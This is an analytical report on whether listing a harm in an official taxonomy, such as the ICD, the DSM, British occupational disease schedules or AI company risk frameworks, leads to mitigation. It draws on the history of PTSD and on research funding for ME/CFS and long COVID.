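# How naming a failure mode in risk taxonomies shapes whether it is mitigated

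## Official lists of harms and what being listed can change

Governments, professional associations and companies keep official lists of diseases, workplace hazards and machine failures. The best known is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's coding system for illness and causes of death. Other lists cover the diseases for which a worker can claim compensation, or the risks that an AI company promises to test for before it releases a model. This report calls such lists official taxonomies and each named item an entry. An entry has consequences that an item in a textbook's index does not. For example, a hospital can bill under it, or an employer may have to report it.

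Campaigners for a neglected disease often work for years to get it onto an official list, because they believe doctors, funders and regulators will then act. People hope lists of AI risks will have the same effect. The idea is plausible but hard to test, because the harms that get listed tend to be ones people were already worried about.

### Who keeps the lists

The ICD has the strongest legal basis. Under the constitution of the World Health Organization (WHO), the latest revision of the ICD is the international standard for health statistics, and the eleventh revision, ICD-11, took effect on 1 January 2022. It has more than 17,000 diagnostic categories. Governments, scientific societies and individual experts can all propose changes, and WHO has processed more than 18,000 proposals from 99 countries, according to its *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). A new category must be useful to the people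 who work with the ICD, and there must be "sufficient evidence that a health condition exists" (WHO, *ICD-11 Implementation*). New categories are added slowly. Stanfill (2023) told a US advisory committee that minor changes come out every year, but changes large enough to affect the statistics wait for a five-year cycle.

Countries adopt the revisions at their own pace. About 132 countries are at some stage of implementing ICD-11, and WHO doesn't penalize the others. The United States still uses ICD-10-CM, its own version of the tenth revision. Two federal agencies hear proposals for new American codes at public meetings, and the Department of Health and Human Services then decides on them, according to CDC's *ICD-10 Coordination and Maintenance Committee*.

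The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) gets its authority from its users, not from a treaty. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) owns the manual, first published it in 1952, and earns several million dollars a year from it. In *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM)*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper describes American insurers that routinely want a DSM diagnosis before they pay for care, and schools that must give extra support to children with particular diagnoses. Many clinical social workers doubt the manual's validity but record its diagnoses anyway because insurance forms require them.

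Anyone may propose a change to the DSM. The American Psychiatric Association's *Submit Proposals for Making Changes to DSM-5-TR* requires most proposers to supply data on validity, reliability and clinical usefulness, and to consider what harm the change could do. A steering committee reviews the evidence and invites public comment, and the association's trustees decide. Removing a diagnosis has at times been more contentious. The second edition classed homosexuality as a disorder, and the APA removed it in 1973 after protests by gay activists. The dispute was so heated that the question went to a vote of the members. WBHM (2026) reported that the next edition will be an online "living document" that the association can update more easily, but that it has no fixed date yet.

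Schedules of occupational disease are shorter and more narrowly defined. Great Britain has more than 70 "prescribed diseases", each tied to certain jobs or exposures, and an employee disabled by one of them can claim a state benefit. Ministers decide which diseases to list, with advice from the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council (IIAC), which is made up of scientists, a lawyer, and equal numbers of employers' and employees' representatives. In slides for the Scottish Parliament, Rushton (2023), the council's chair, explained that officials may presume a listed disease was caused by the claimant's job, so the claimant need not prove it from scratch.

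That presumption requires that the job more likely than not caused the disease. This is hard to show for a condition such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which smoking also causes and which looks the same either way. For such conditions, the council generally wants several independent studies showing that the job more than doubles the risk, according to its annual report (IIAC, 2024). Suppose workers in some job fall ill at R times the ordinary rate. Of every R cases among them, one would have happened anyway and the work caused the other R − 1, so the chance that a given case is occupational is (R − 1)/R. This exceeds one half when R exceeds 2. At R = 1.5, the job caused a third of the cases, but none of those workers gets the presumption.

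Firefighters are in roughly this position. WHO's cancer agency classes firefighting as a definite cause of cancer but estimates that it less than doubles the risk of each of the various cancers, and the council has not recommended an entry. The workers' health magazine Hazards objects that the doubling rule makes real cases harder to recognise, and cites shift work with breast cancer and diesel exhaust with lung cancer as pairs the schedule omits.

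AI risk frameworks are much newer. The US standards agency NIST published one in January 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI published their own later that year. A company framework usually lists tracked categories, which are risks the company commits to test for, and sets thresholds that trigger safeguards. The frameworks differ in which model behaviours they name, and at least as much in what they require anyone to do about those behaviours.

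### How an entry can lead to action

An entry can lead to action through recording, payment, research funding or regulation, and each works by its own chain of steps.

A clinician writes down a diagnosis, and a coder assigns it a code. The hospital or death registry sends the code to a statistics office, which counts the cases under each code, and a ministry looks for trends in the counts. If a condition has no code of its own, the coder files it under "other" or the closest entry, and nobody who uses the data later can tell that it was diagnosed.

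Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examine this kind of disappearance in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which covers classification systems from the ICD to racial categories under apartheid. They treat a classification as infrastructure. Once it is built into forms and software, people use it without noticing the choices behind it, which favour some points of view and hide others. In one of their cases, nurses classified their tasks so that hospitals would see, count and pay for work that had gone unrecorded. This made the nurses more visible, but managers might also use the same categories to control them. On Bowker and Star's account, a list itself has some influence on what people do, even after the people who wrote it are no longer involved. Cooper's history of the DSM is consistent with this. The psychiatrists who wrote the 1980 edition expected research to refine its categories, but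 so many institutions came to depend on them that revision now causes widespread disruption, and many categories have hardly changed.

Listing a diagnosis can affect payment because its code goes on the bill. CMS is the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans. According to its *Health Care Code Sets* (2024), American providers must put ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes on all inpatient and outpatient claims, and Medicare's contractors use them to decide whether the patient's insurance covers the service. For a hospital stay, the diagnosis also helps determine the patient's payment group. A code makes it possible to process a claim, but it "is not a guarantee of coverage or payment", according to CMS's *Coding*.

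Research money follows listed diagnoses because grant applicants have to say whom they will study, and reviewers need to believe that another team could find the same sort of patient. Published criteria make both possible, and after 1980 researchers quickly began recruiting by DSM criteria. A determined funder can still organise research differently. In *You Aren't In The DSM*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab recounts that around the publication of the DSM-5 in 2013, Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, publicly distanced his institute from the manual and announced a research programme built on genetics and neuroscience.

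Before a listed harm is regulated, a legislature or agency must decide to attach an obligation to the entry, and someone must then check compliance. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, California's Department of Developmental Services was obliged to provide services to people with autistic disorder, but a diagnosis of Asperger's disorder did not create that obligation, even though both conditions were in the DSM.

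### Four degrees of naming

"The harm has a name" can therefore mean several things, and arguments about naming go wrong when people switch between these meanings. In the weakest sense, it means only that people use a term for the harm. British footballers, journalists and members of parliament talk about neurodegenerative disease in sport, and the players' association has lobbied IIAC about it. The council pointed out that the phrase covers several diseases with different pathologies, and concentrated on the one with the best evidence, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a disease of the motor nerves). In its 2023–24 report, it was still deciding whether to recommend anything.

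The second degree is an entry. The DSM of 1968 described "anxiety neurosis" in a couple of loose sentences about anxious over-concern that might extend to panic. Two psychiatrists using that description could disagree about the same patient. The third degree, a case definition, is meant to prevent such disagreement. A diagnosis of generalized anxiety disorder now requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months, three or more of six listed symptoms, and significant distress or impairment. Many entries lack a case definition. Aftab notes that only 201 of the 383 diagnoses in the DSM-IV of 1994 had defined criteria. The fourth degree is a duty attached to the entry, like California's duty to serve people with autistic disorder.

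Clinicians and officials can still depart from the text of a list. Cooper cites a study in which most of the children diagnosed with Asperger's did not meet the manual's criteria for it. In Britain, officials were turning down claims from workers whose papers gave their illness as progressive massive fibrosis, even though this is a late stage of pneumoconiosis, a dust disease of the lungs that is on the schedule. IIAC had to ask the benefits department to change its guidance.

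### Why the count is a poor guide

The obvious way to find out whether listing helps is to look at the number of cases before and after. Unfortunately the number on record is a product of three things:

recorded cases = true cases × share recognised × share recorded

The share recognised is the proportion of true cases that a doctor or inspector identifies for what they are. The share recorded is the proportion of those that reach the statistics under the right entry. (The formula leaves out people counted by mistake, who would have to be added.)

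Suppose a disease affects 10,000 workers. Doctors recognise 40 per cent of cases and half of those are coded correctly, so the official figure is 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2,000. The disease then gets its own entry with a clear case definition, and employers install better ventilation. True cases fall to 7,000, but doctors now recognise 60 per cent of them and coders record 80 per cent of those, so the official figure is 7,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 3,360. The count has risen by 68 per cent even though the disease has become 30 per cent less common, and a newspaper could mistake the increase for an epidemic.

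Autism in California is the best-studied real case. The state's autism caseload grew from 4,446 in 1992 to 28,046 in 2005, and King and Bearman (2009), in *Diagnostic change and the increased prevalence of autism*, asked how much of this growth came from changes in diagnosis. They followed individual files, whereas earlier researchers had mostly compared totals, which can mislead when several totals are rising together. Their sample was the 7,003 clients with an autism diagnosis who were born before 1987 and so were old enough to have had a diagnosis before the criteria changed in 1994. Of these, 631 had entered the system with a diagnosis of mental retardation alone (the term then used for intellectual disability) and acquired the autism diagnosis later. Clinicians added autism to the earlier diagnosis in 95 per cent of these cases and replaced the earlier diagnosis with autism in the rest.

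King and Bearman compared each year with 2005, adjusting for changes in the clients' own condition. The odds of acquiring the diagnosis were 1.68 times as high in 1994, when the DSM-IV appeared, and 1.55 to 1.82 times as high in 1998, 2000, 2001 and 2002, when the DSM or California's own guidelines changed again. They were also high in 1999, which King and Bearman attributed to a lag. The DSM revision of 2000 did not specifically alter the criteria for autistic disorder, so training and attention probably contributed too, alongside changes in wording.

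King and Bearman used a model to extrapolate from 631 people to the whole caseload. They assumed that 8 per cent of people with a retardation diagnosis would qualify as autistic under the newest practices. For each year, they multiplied the number of those people not yet diagnosed as autistic by the extra probability of diagnosis that the year's practices brought, then added up the years. They estimated that the pathway from retardation to autism accounted for 26.4 per cent of the increase, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 36 per cent. The estimate covers only that pathway and depends on the 8 per cent assumption. It would be about 17 per cent if they had assumed 5 per cent, and about 34 per cent if they had assumed 10 per cent.

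The extrapolation is the estimate's weak point. Grether, Rosen and colleagues (2009), in *Investigation of Shifts in Autism Reporting*, checked electronic codes from the same department against paper records for samples of children born between 1987 and 1997, and found no shift from retardation alone to retardation with autism. King and Bearman had extended their estimate to these younger cohorts. They did see 1,101 added diagnoses among later-born clients, so the disagreement is unresolved. Their finding that people's odds of an autism diagnosis rose when diagnostic practice changed looks solid, but the figure of a quarter calls for more caution.

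Other researchers have split the growth into factors, as in the formula. *A comparison of temporal trends in United States autism prevalence* describes an analysis of California data that put the effect of new criteria at 2.2-fold, of milder cases at 1.56-fold and of earlier diagnosis at 1.24-fold. Together these multiply to about 4.2, against an observed rise of seven- to eightfold, which leaves a factor of a little under two unexplained. That remainder is uncertain because the 2.2 came from a Finnish comparison with a much older definition of autism than the one California was replacing.

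The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people can learn how they are classified and change in response, which may then force the classifiers to revise the category. He called this a looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality, a rare diagnosis until the 1970s. As therapists and television spread the idea, patients came forward in large numbers with more and more personalities each, and the textbook description changed to match. If Hacking is right, listing a harm can change the number of true cases as well as uncover them, a difficulty that better estimates of the shares would not remove. How much this matters depends on the harm. Diagnosing a lung scarred by dust does not change the scarring, although the worker may well start to behave differently.

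### Three views of what listing does

The most hopeful view is that listing a harm causes people to act on it. Supporters of this view can point to presumptions in compensation claims, billing codes and grant criteria, which save people from having to argue the case from the beginning and stay in effect after public interest has faded.

Sceptics answer that campaigns and disasters cause both the listing and the action. IIAC looked again at cancer in firefighters because the Fire Brigades Union wrote to it after a worrying study. A union that can bring a disease to a council's attention can also press employers for cleaner equipment. If the equipment improves soon after the disease is listed, the listing may have contributed nothing.

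A more pessimistic view is that listing can substitute for action. An entry is easy to add, and officials can point to it when critics ask what they have done. Britain's disablement benefit, for example, is a no-fault payment from the state. It helps a sick worker, but it does not by itself remove the dust or give the employer a reason to. An entry that secures compensation may reduce the pressure for mitigation, which means making a harm less frequent or less severe.

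All three could be true, for different harms or for the same harm at different times. They make different predictions, and some comparisons can distinguish them, provided someone measures the harm itself with a survey or test that does not depend on the list.

Two countries may share a disease and the science about it but list it decades apart. If prevention follows the listing date in each country, that is some evidence that listing encourages prevention, though the countries' unions and courts also differ. Comparing two similar conditions within one country avoids that problem, but the conditions will still differ in how common, disabling or well understood they are.

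Comparing jobs just above and below the boundary for listing gives a cleaner test of what listing changes. Under the doubling rule, a job that raises the risk of a disease 2.1 times is likely to reach the schedule, while one that raises it 1.9 times is not, though the two are almost equally dangerous. If conditions then improve only in the listed job, the listing is probably part of the reason. If claims rise in that job but exposure stays the same, that would support the pessimistic view that listing leads to compensation without prevention.

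When an entry is removed from a list and later restored, the same harm can be compared with and without a listing. If the injuries continue after the removal, the hopeful view predicts that treatment and research will fall off and then recover once the entry returns. Sceptics expect them to track the strength of the campaign throughout, whatever is on the list. Keepers of lists rarely drop an entry without a reason, so the comparison has to account for that reason. One such case is the psychiatric diagnosis for lasting reactions to extreme stress, which the APA listed, dropped and then restored as post-traumatic stress disorder.

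## Post-traumatic stress disorder: listed, dropped and restored

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting reaction to an extreme event such as combat, rape or a disaster. People with PTSD relive the event in flashbacks or nightmares, avoid reminders of it, and often feel numb or constantly on guard. The APA listed a forerunner of the diagnosis in 1952, dropped it in 1968, and listed PTSD in 1980. During the twelve years without an entry, many of the American soldiers who came home from Vietnam fell ill.

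### The entry that disappeared

The forerunner of post-traumatic stress disorder was called "gross stress reaction". It applied to more or less normal people who had been through intolerable stress in combat or in a civilian catastrophe, such as a fire or an earthquake. The editors meant it as a temporary diagnosis. According to the text reprinted in *Diagnosing Liability* (Smith, 2011), they expected the condition to clear quickly with prompt treatment, and if it persisted, the doctor had to find a more definitive label.

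The second edition, DSM-II, had no such entry. The closest was "adjustment reaction of adult life", whose examples included fear in combat, "manifested by trembling, running and hiding". Bloom (2000) points out in *Our Hearts and Our Hopes are Turned to Peace* that an unwanted pregnancy came under the same heading.

Nobody has established why the APA dropped the entry. The psychiatrist Nancy Andreasen, who later chaired the committee that wrote the PTSD entry, calls the reasons "obscure" in *Acute and Delayed Posttraumatic Stress Disorders* (2004). The editors wanted the manual to match the ICD, and they may never have treated war neurosis. Chaim Shatan, a psychoanalyst who campaigned for the veterans, suspected that someone wanted to limit what the Veterans Administration (VA) might have to pay for former soldiers' medical care and pensions. The sociologist Wilbur Scott, who wrote the most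 detailed history of the episode, found no specific reason for the removal.

### What veterans could not claim

The VA provided care and compensation only for "service-connected" conditions, and it did not count psychiatric symptoms that first appeared more than a year after discharge. Many veterans broke down later than that, and VA psychiatrists had no diagnosis that tied those symptoms to the war. The psychiatrists often recorded schizophrenia or a "character disorder" instead, which according to Smith ruled out compensation.

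The gap also mattered in court. A public defender argued that a client, a Vietnam veteran charged with destroying property, had been suffering from traumatic war neurosis. The judge rejected the defence because DSM-II contained no such diagnosis.

The removal does not explain all of this. Gross stress reaction was short-lived by definition, and Bloom notes that the first DSM did not cover delayed reactions either. Even if the APA had kept the entry, a man whose nightmares began two years after discharge would probably still have failed VA's test.

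Officials also doubted there was much of a problem. In 1967 some in the military were reporting less psychiatric illness in Vietnam than in earlier wars. In the early 1970s the VA estimated that 5 per cent of Vietnam veterans had combat-related psychological symptoms. Shatan and his colleague Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, guessed that 20 per cent had serious psychological problems.

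### The campaign for a new entry

Shatan and Lifton had been sitting in on "rap groups", in which members of Vietnam Veterans Against the War talked about what they had seen and done. In May 1972 Shatan described in the *New York Times* a "post-Vietnam syndrome" of guilt, rage, numbness and alienation that set in long after the fighting. A national conference of veterans, clinicians and chaplains followed in 1973. The APA removed homosexuality from the manual the same year, and the veterans' supporters concluded that they too could contest what was in it.

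Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the third edition, at first saw no need for a new diagnosis, and prominent researchers had advised him against one. Under pressure, he appointed a committee of six, chaired by Andreasen, that included three of the campaigners, Shatan and Lifton among them. McFarlane and Kilpatrick (2021), in *Historical Roots of the PTSD Construct*, summarise Scott's account, in which the campaigners had to convince the rest of the committee, saw Andreasen's vote as key, and brought in psychiatrists who had studied concentration-camp survivors.

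Andreasen had seen the same symptoms in patients with severe burns. By her own account, she agreed with the campaigners' purpose but thought a diagnosis for Vietnam alone was too narrow, since civilians developed the syndrome too. The campaigners widened their proposal to a "catastrophic stress disorder" with a subtype for combat reactions, and the committee changed the name and removed the subtype. The entry published in DSM-III in 1980 required specified symptoms after a stressor "that would evoke significant symptoms of distress in almost everyone". It also recognised the delayed form that VA's one-year rule had excluded, in which symptoms began more than six months after the event.

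Accounts differ on how good the evidence was. Andreasen writes that the criteria drew on an extensive literature. Smith reports that Shatan and Lifton could offer only anecdotal evidence, mainly that some VA doctors had for years been writing "traumatic war neurosis" on patients' charts, and that the moral case may have counted for more. The Institute of Medicine's *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (2006), a review by the US National Academies, also found that the entry rested on clinicians' informal experience, not on formal studies. Descriptions of traumatised people had been published by 1980, but they are weaker evidence than a test of the criteria.

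### What followed 1980

VA acted on the new entry within months. It authorised compensation for delayed PTSD in October 1980 and then received a growing number of claims, mainly from Vietnam veterans, according to *Assessment of Viet Nam veterans for posttraumatic stress disorder*. VA regulations later required the official rating a claim to send back any report whose diagnosis did not conform to the DSM-IV, as the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *PTSD Compensation and Military Service* (2007) shows.

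A U.S. House of Representatives hearing was told that the number of veterans compensated for PTSD rose 79.5 per cent between fiscal years 1999 and 2004, from 120,265 to 215,871, while the number compensated for any disability rose 12.2 per cent. *A Political Debate On Stress Disorder* (Vedantam, 2005) reported that annual PTSD payments rose from $1.7 billion to $4.3 billion over the same period. The average payment per recipient therefore rose from about $14,000 to $20,000, so spending grew because more veterans received compensation and because each received more on average.

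By September 2025 the number had reached 1,760,497, or 27.8 per cent of all compensated veterans, according to VA figures in VA Claims Insider's *Top 10 Most Common VA Disability Claims* (2026). Compensation for all conditions came to about $186 billion that year, including payments to survivors (MOAA's *VBA Unveils FY 2025 Benefits Distribution*). PTSD's share is hard to determine because the average recipient has seven rated disabilities, which VA combines into one rating.

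Research and treatment also expanded. Congress ordered a National Center for PTSD in 1984, and VA opened it in 1989 to do research and train clinicians. McFarlane and Kilpatrick credit the entry with giving researchers who studied rape, combat and disasters a common measure of their effects, so they could compare findings. Before 1980, they write, professional interest in trauma rose with each war and then faded. After 1980 it lasted, as one would expect if an entry keeps attention on a harm after the campaign is over.

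Their history of rape research complicates the story, however. Researchers published only 16 articles on rape in English before 1973, but 453 between 1974 and 1989. Much of the funding came from a federal centre for rape research that feminist campaigners had won from Congress in 1975. It made its first grant in 1976, four years before PTSD was in the manual. Edna Foa and Patricia Resick both started out on its grants. Foa went on to develop prolonged exposure, in which patients repeatedly recount the trauma and approach what they have been avoiding. Resick developed cognitive processing therapy, in which patients re-examine what they believe about the trauma. Both are now standard treatments for PTSD, and both owe something to a funding decision that had nothing to do with the DSM.

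An entry can also fail to attract research. In 1990 the WHO listed "enduring personality change after catastrophic experience" in the ICD-10, with loose criteria such as a hostile attitude to the world and a feeling of emptiness. Hardly anyone studied it. Maercker (2021), in *Development of the new CPTSD diagnosis for ICD-11*, reports that no study or case report had applied it to survivors of childhood abuse or sexual violence. The ICD-11 replaced it with complex PTSD, which has a short list of defined symptoms. In a field study, clinicians agreed on the new diagnosis 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the old one. The number of papers with complex PTSD in the title rose from 9 in 2014 to 31 in 2020.

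The numbers are small, and the rise began before the ICD-11 was published, when researchers had seen only a draft. Still, both conditions were on an official list, and the research went to the one with a usable case definition.

### One population, two prevalence figures

In the 1980s the US government paid for two studies of how many Vietnam veterans had PTSD. The National Vietnam Veterans Readjustment Study put the figure at 15.2 per cent of the men who had served there, while the Vietnam Experience Study put it at 2.2 per cent. Both teams drew large random samples from military records and measured the disorder more than ten years after the troops had left.

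Thompson, Gottesman and Zalewski (2006), in *Reconciling disparate prevalence rates of PTSD in large samples*, went back to the raw data to find out why the two studies' rates differed. The Readjustment Study had combined several instruments, set low cut-off scores and asked about the past six months. The Experience Study had used a single interview with nine symptom questions, applied the criteria strictly and asked only about the past month.

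The reanalysis used two instruments from each study. Its narrow definition of PTSD required a man to be positive on both, and its broad definition on at least one.

| Men with current combat-related PTSD | Readjustment Study | Experience Study |
|---|---|---|
| Served in Vietnam, as first published | 15.2% | 2.2% |
| Served in Vietnam, narrow definition | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Served in Vietnam, broad definition | 15.8% | 12.2% |
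| Served elsewhere, narrow definition | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Served elsewhere, broad definition | 8.4% | 4.8% |

Most of the disagreement disappears once the definitions match. Within each study, the choice of definition changes the rate about fivefold. Even small choices had large effects. On one questionnaire in the Readjustment Study, lowering the cut-off from 107 points to 89 raised the rate from 6.0 to 20.9 per cent, which is close to the range between VA's estimate and the campaigners' guess in the early 1970s. When Thompson and colleagues applied the APA's revised 1987 criteria to the same answers from the Experience Study's interviews, the rate rose from 2.4 to 4.7 per cent.

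Neither definition gives the true rate, since there was no independent test to check them against. The broad one includes something besides combat trauma, because 5 to 8 per cent of men who never served in Vietnam also met it. The narrow one probably excludes some men who were ill. In the formula for recorded cases, changing the definition changed the share recognised while the number of ill veterans stayed the same.

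### Did the entry cause the response?

There is a strong case that listing PTSD in the manual led to compensation. VA's rules referred to the manual, and VA paid for delayed PTSD within months of its appearance there. Before that, many veterans with the same symptoms had received a diagnosis that disqualified them. Veterans might still have got some compensation without the APA, because the one-year rule was VA's own and Congress could have told VA to change it.

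Congress was already acting. Senator Alan Cranston's bill for readjustment counselling passed the Senate in 1973 and 1975, but the House, where Second World War veterans dominated, blocked it. In 1979 Congress ordered VA to set up a network of counselling centres for Vietnam veterans, a year before DSM-III listed the disorder. The sceptics' explanation, that a campaign produces both the listing and the action, fits those centres well. It fits the hospitals less well because, according to Psychotherapy Networker's *The Politics of PTSD*, they began treating trauma as such only after DSM-III came out.

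Most of the rigorous research on PTSD came after the entry, so it seems unlikely that such research established the disorder and led to both the entry and the care. If it had, the entry itself would have mattered little. By 2006 the Institute of Medicine judged the evidence for PTSD's core features robust and found them consistent across countries. It also noted that no laboratory test could diagnose the disorder, and it could find no long-term studies adequate to show whether PTSD stays distinct from other disorders over time.

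The removal and restoration are a weaker test of how listing a disorder affects its treatment than they seem, because other things changed too. The APA removed a loosely worded diagnosis for short-lived reactions and later added one with explicit criteria that covered delayed and chronic illness. The removal coincided with the height of the war, and the restoration came after a decade of campaigning. Nobody seems to have measured how well VA treated traumatised veterans before 1968, so there is no baseline for judging the years without an entry. The same problem would arise if an AI company dropped a risk from its list and nobody had been measuring that risk beforehand.

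Veterans had the symptoms when there was no official name for them, and some lost money and care because the name was missing. This history cannot show how much of the later research and treatment would have happened without an official name.

### Does a pension distort the diagnosis?

PTSD is unusual among psychiatric diagnoses because its criteria include a cause. A clinician who diagnoses it also attributes the illness to an event for which somebody may be liable. Critics have long worried about how this affects patients and doctors. In the 1880s Herbert Page, a surgeon for a British railway, suggested that the prospect of compensation prolonged the symptoms of passengers hurt in accidents, perhaps without their knowing it. Doctors later called this "compensation neurosis".

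In 2005, the modern version of the objection led VA to announce a review of 72,000 PTSD awards. VA's inspector general had examined a sample of 2,100 PTSD files and found that more than a quarter lacked adequate proof of a stressful event in service, according to California Healthline's *Department of Veterans Affairs To Review Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Claims*. The VA Office of Inspector General (2005) also argued that subjective judgements made ratings inconsistent. Average annual payments ranged from $6,961 in Illinois to $12,004 in New Mexico, though those averages covered every kind of disability.

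It then rechecked the 2,100 files itself and cancelled the larger review, the Department of Veterans Affairs said. A file without proof of a stressor is not necessarily a false claim, especially as the law tells officials to resolve reasonable doubt in the veteran's favour. Veterans' groups make the same point more bluntly. Whitmore, in *Congressional Statement of VFW National Commander Carol Whitmore*, told Congress in 2026 that fraud is rare and that PTSD is real. (The VFW, or Veterans of Foreign Wars, had lobbied against Cranston's bill in the 1970s.)

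Withholding a pension distorts diagnosis, as offering one does. In 1938 Britain decided to pay no pensions for psychiatric injury in future wars. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recorded "lack of moral fibre" instead of a diagnosis for airmen who became too disturbed to fly, and they lost their rank. American psychiatrists who wrote "character disorder" on veterans' charts also had no diagnosis available that would qualify for payment.

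The present count may still be inaccurate. Money and awareness encourage claims, and the APA has loosened the definition since 1980 by dropping the requirement that the event be outside normal human experience. Andreasen herself objected that the same diagnosis could now cover a death-camp survivor and someone who had been in a car accident. The growth in claims is therefore poor evidence of how many veterans are ill, but that doesn't show that the pension system invented the disorder. Even on the narrow definition, both surveys found PTSD in men who had served in Vietnam and almost none in those who had not.

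### Better care is not prevention

Treatment improved more slowly than compensation. *VA Health Care*, a 2005 report by the congressional auditors at GAO, found that VA did not plan to fully carry out 23 of 24 recommendations on PTSD care until 2007 or later. VA's expert committee had first made ten of these in 1985.

Preventing PTSD means exposing fewer people to trauma or protecting them better when it happens. Research from the Second World War suggested how an army might do this. Psychiatric casualties rose with the intensity of the fighting, but units with good morale and leadership had fewer of them at the same intensity. In Vietnam the army rotated soldiers in and out individually, which weakened the bonds within units. The DSM entry gave veterans who were already ill a diagnosis and a basis for a claim, but it placed no duty on the commanders and governments who make such decisions.

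## Chronic fatigue syndrome and long COVID: similar symptoms, unequal funding

After post-traumatic stress disorder entered the DSM, compensation and research grew quickly. Myalgic encephalomyelitis, also called chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), has had a code in the ICD since about 1969, but for most of that time it has received very little research funding. It causes exhaustion, often lasting years, that rest does not relieve and exertion makes worse. There is no diagnostic test. Long COVID, in which symptoms last for months after a coronavirus infection, can look much the same, and some people with it also meet the criteria for ME/CFS. Patients coined the term "long COVID" in May 2020. By the end of that year, the US Congress had approved about $1.15 billion for research on it.

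### One illness, two names and two codes

The term "myalgic encephalomyelitis" dates from a 1955 outbreak at London's Royal Free Hospital, according to Endotext's *Chronic Fatigue Syndrome*. In the 1980s, American doctors called a similar illness "chronic Epstein-Barr virus syndrome", after its supposed cause. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, asked a group of clinicians to write a case definition for researchers. By then there was evidence that the virus was unrelated to many cases, so in 1988 the group named the illness "chronic fatigue syndrome", after the one symptom all the patients shared. The CDC has since repeated experts' warnings that this name can trivialise the illness and stigmatise the people who have it.

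The American ICD-10-CM listed ME in its chapter on the nervous system but put chronic fatigue syndrome under general symptoms, where it shared a code with unspecified chronic fatigue. As a result, nobody using the coded data could tell patients with the syndrome from people who had simply been tired for a long time. A joint code for ME/CFS took effect only on 1 October 2022, so ME's half-century in the ICD helped American patients less than its length suggests.

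Most people with ME/CFS have no diagnosis to code. Between 836,000 and 2.5 million Americans have the illness, and doctors have diagnosed fewer than 20 per cent of them, according to *Reframing Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome (ME/CFS)*.

### Does the name change what doctors think?

Many patients blame the name for the way doctors treat them. Leonard Jason, a psychologist at DePaul University in Chicago, tested this idea in the late 1990s. He and his colleagues gave medical students and residents much the same description of a patient with typical CFS symptoms, but with one of three diagnoses: chronic fatigue syndrome, "myalgic encephalopathy" (a variant of ME), or "Florence Nightingale disease", after the nurse, who may have had a similar illness. The trainees all answered the same questions about cause, prognosis and treatment. The table combines results from DePaul University's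 *New Chronic Fatigue Study Fuels Debate On Name Change* (1999) and Jason's slides, which list a sample of 105 trainees.

| Trainees who | Chronic fatigue syndrome | Florence Nightingale disease | Myalgic encephalopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement within two years | 41% | 42% | 16% |
| Thought the cause was medical | 22% | 30% | 39% |
| Proposed psychiatric treatment | 67% | 53% | 48% |

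With three groups of about 35, the gap in expected improvement between the two real names is larger than chance would usually produce. The gaps in the other two rows could each be chance, though all three are in the same direction. Trainees who saw the invented name, which mentions neither fatigue nor the brain, were as hopeful as those who saw "chronic fatigue syndrome", so the medical sound of "encephalopathy" seems to have made the illness look more serious. But their answers about psychiatric treatment were closer to those for ME, which suggests that the word "fatigue" also did some harm.

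A medical-sounding name also had a disadvantage. In *Attitudes regarding chronic fatigue syndrome* (2001), a study of undergraduates and medical trainees, participants who saw the name ME were more likely to assume a biomedical cause but less likely to consider the patient as a possible organ donor.

An Australian team with no part in the American dispute got a similar result by another method. Erueti, Glasziou and colleagues (2012), in *Do you think it's a disease?*, asked 183 medical students at one university to sort 36 conditions into diseases and non-diseases. A few conditions appeared twice, under different names. Of those who answered, 96 per cent classed myalgic encephalomyelitis as a disease and 75 per cent classed chronic fatigue syndrome as one. Similarly, 60 per cent classed "hypertension" as a disease, compared with 48 per cent for "high blood pressure". The team suspected that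 some students had hurried through the list and ticked whatever sounded technical.

These studies make it likely that the name affects a young doctor's first impression. They don't show that it affects grants, because neither team studied the people who award them. Jason had been arguing for a new name since the 1990s, when people told him that changing it would be "reckless and irresponsible", as he recalled in a piece for Oxford University Press (2014). Federal agencies have since moved to "ME/CFS", but research funding is still low. The name "long COVID" sounds no more medical than "chronic fatigue syndrome".

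### Funding compared with burden

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent about $57.6 million on chronic fatigue syndrome from fiscal year 1987 until GAO published *Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* in 2000. It spent $4 million to $6 million a year between 2006 and 2013, according to the page *National Institutes of Health funding* on MEpedia, a wiki about the illness. By late 2025 it was spending roughly $13 million a year, according to CT Mirror (2025).

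Whether that is too little depends on how much illness there is and on what other diseases get. Mirin, Dimmock and Jason (2020), in *The relation between ME/CFS disease burden and research funding in the USA*, set out to measure the shortfall. They expressed burden in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which add the years of life that a disease cuts short to the years people live with it, weighted by how disabling it is. Then they used NIH's own figures for other diseases to fit a regression line relating funding to burden. The height of the line at ME/CFS's burden is the amount NIH would spend if it treated ME/CFS like a typical disease of that size. The measure of underfunding is the ratio

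actual funding ÷ funding predicted from burden

In 2017, ME/CFS received about 0.07 times the NIH funding that its disease burden would predict, so its funding would have had to rise roughly 14-fold to match the prediction. No other disease in NIH's analysis was funded so far below its predicted level. Mirin and his colleagues put the burden of ME/CFS at twice that of HIV/AIDS and more than half that of breast cancer.

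The same three researchers had earlier estimated the burden at 714,000 DALYs. That implied funding of $188 million a year, about 25 times what NIH was then spending, according to MEAction's *Dimmock, Mirin & Jason*. The gap later fell from 25-fold to 14-fold, probably mostly because NIH had announced that it would double its spending to about $15 million in 2017. CT Mirror gives a newer figure of 40-fold, presumably higher because COVID has caused many more cases of ME/CFS.

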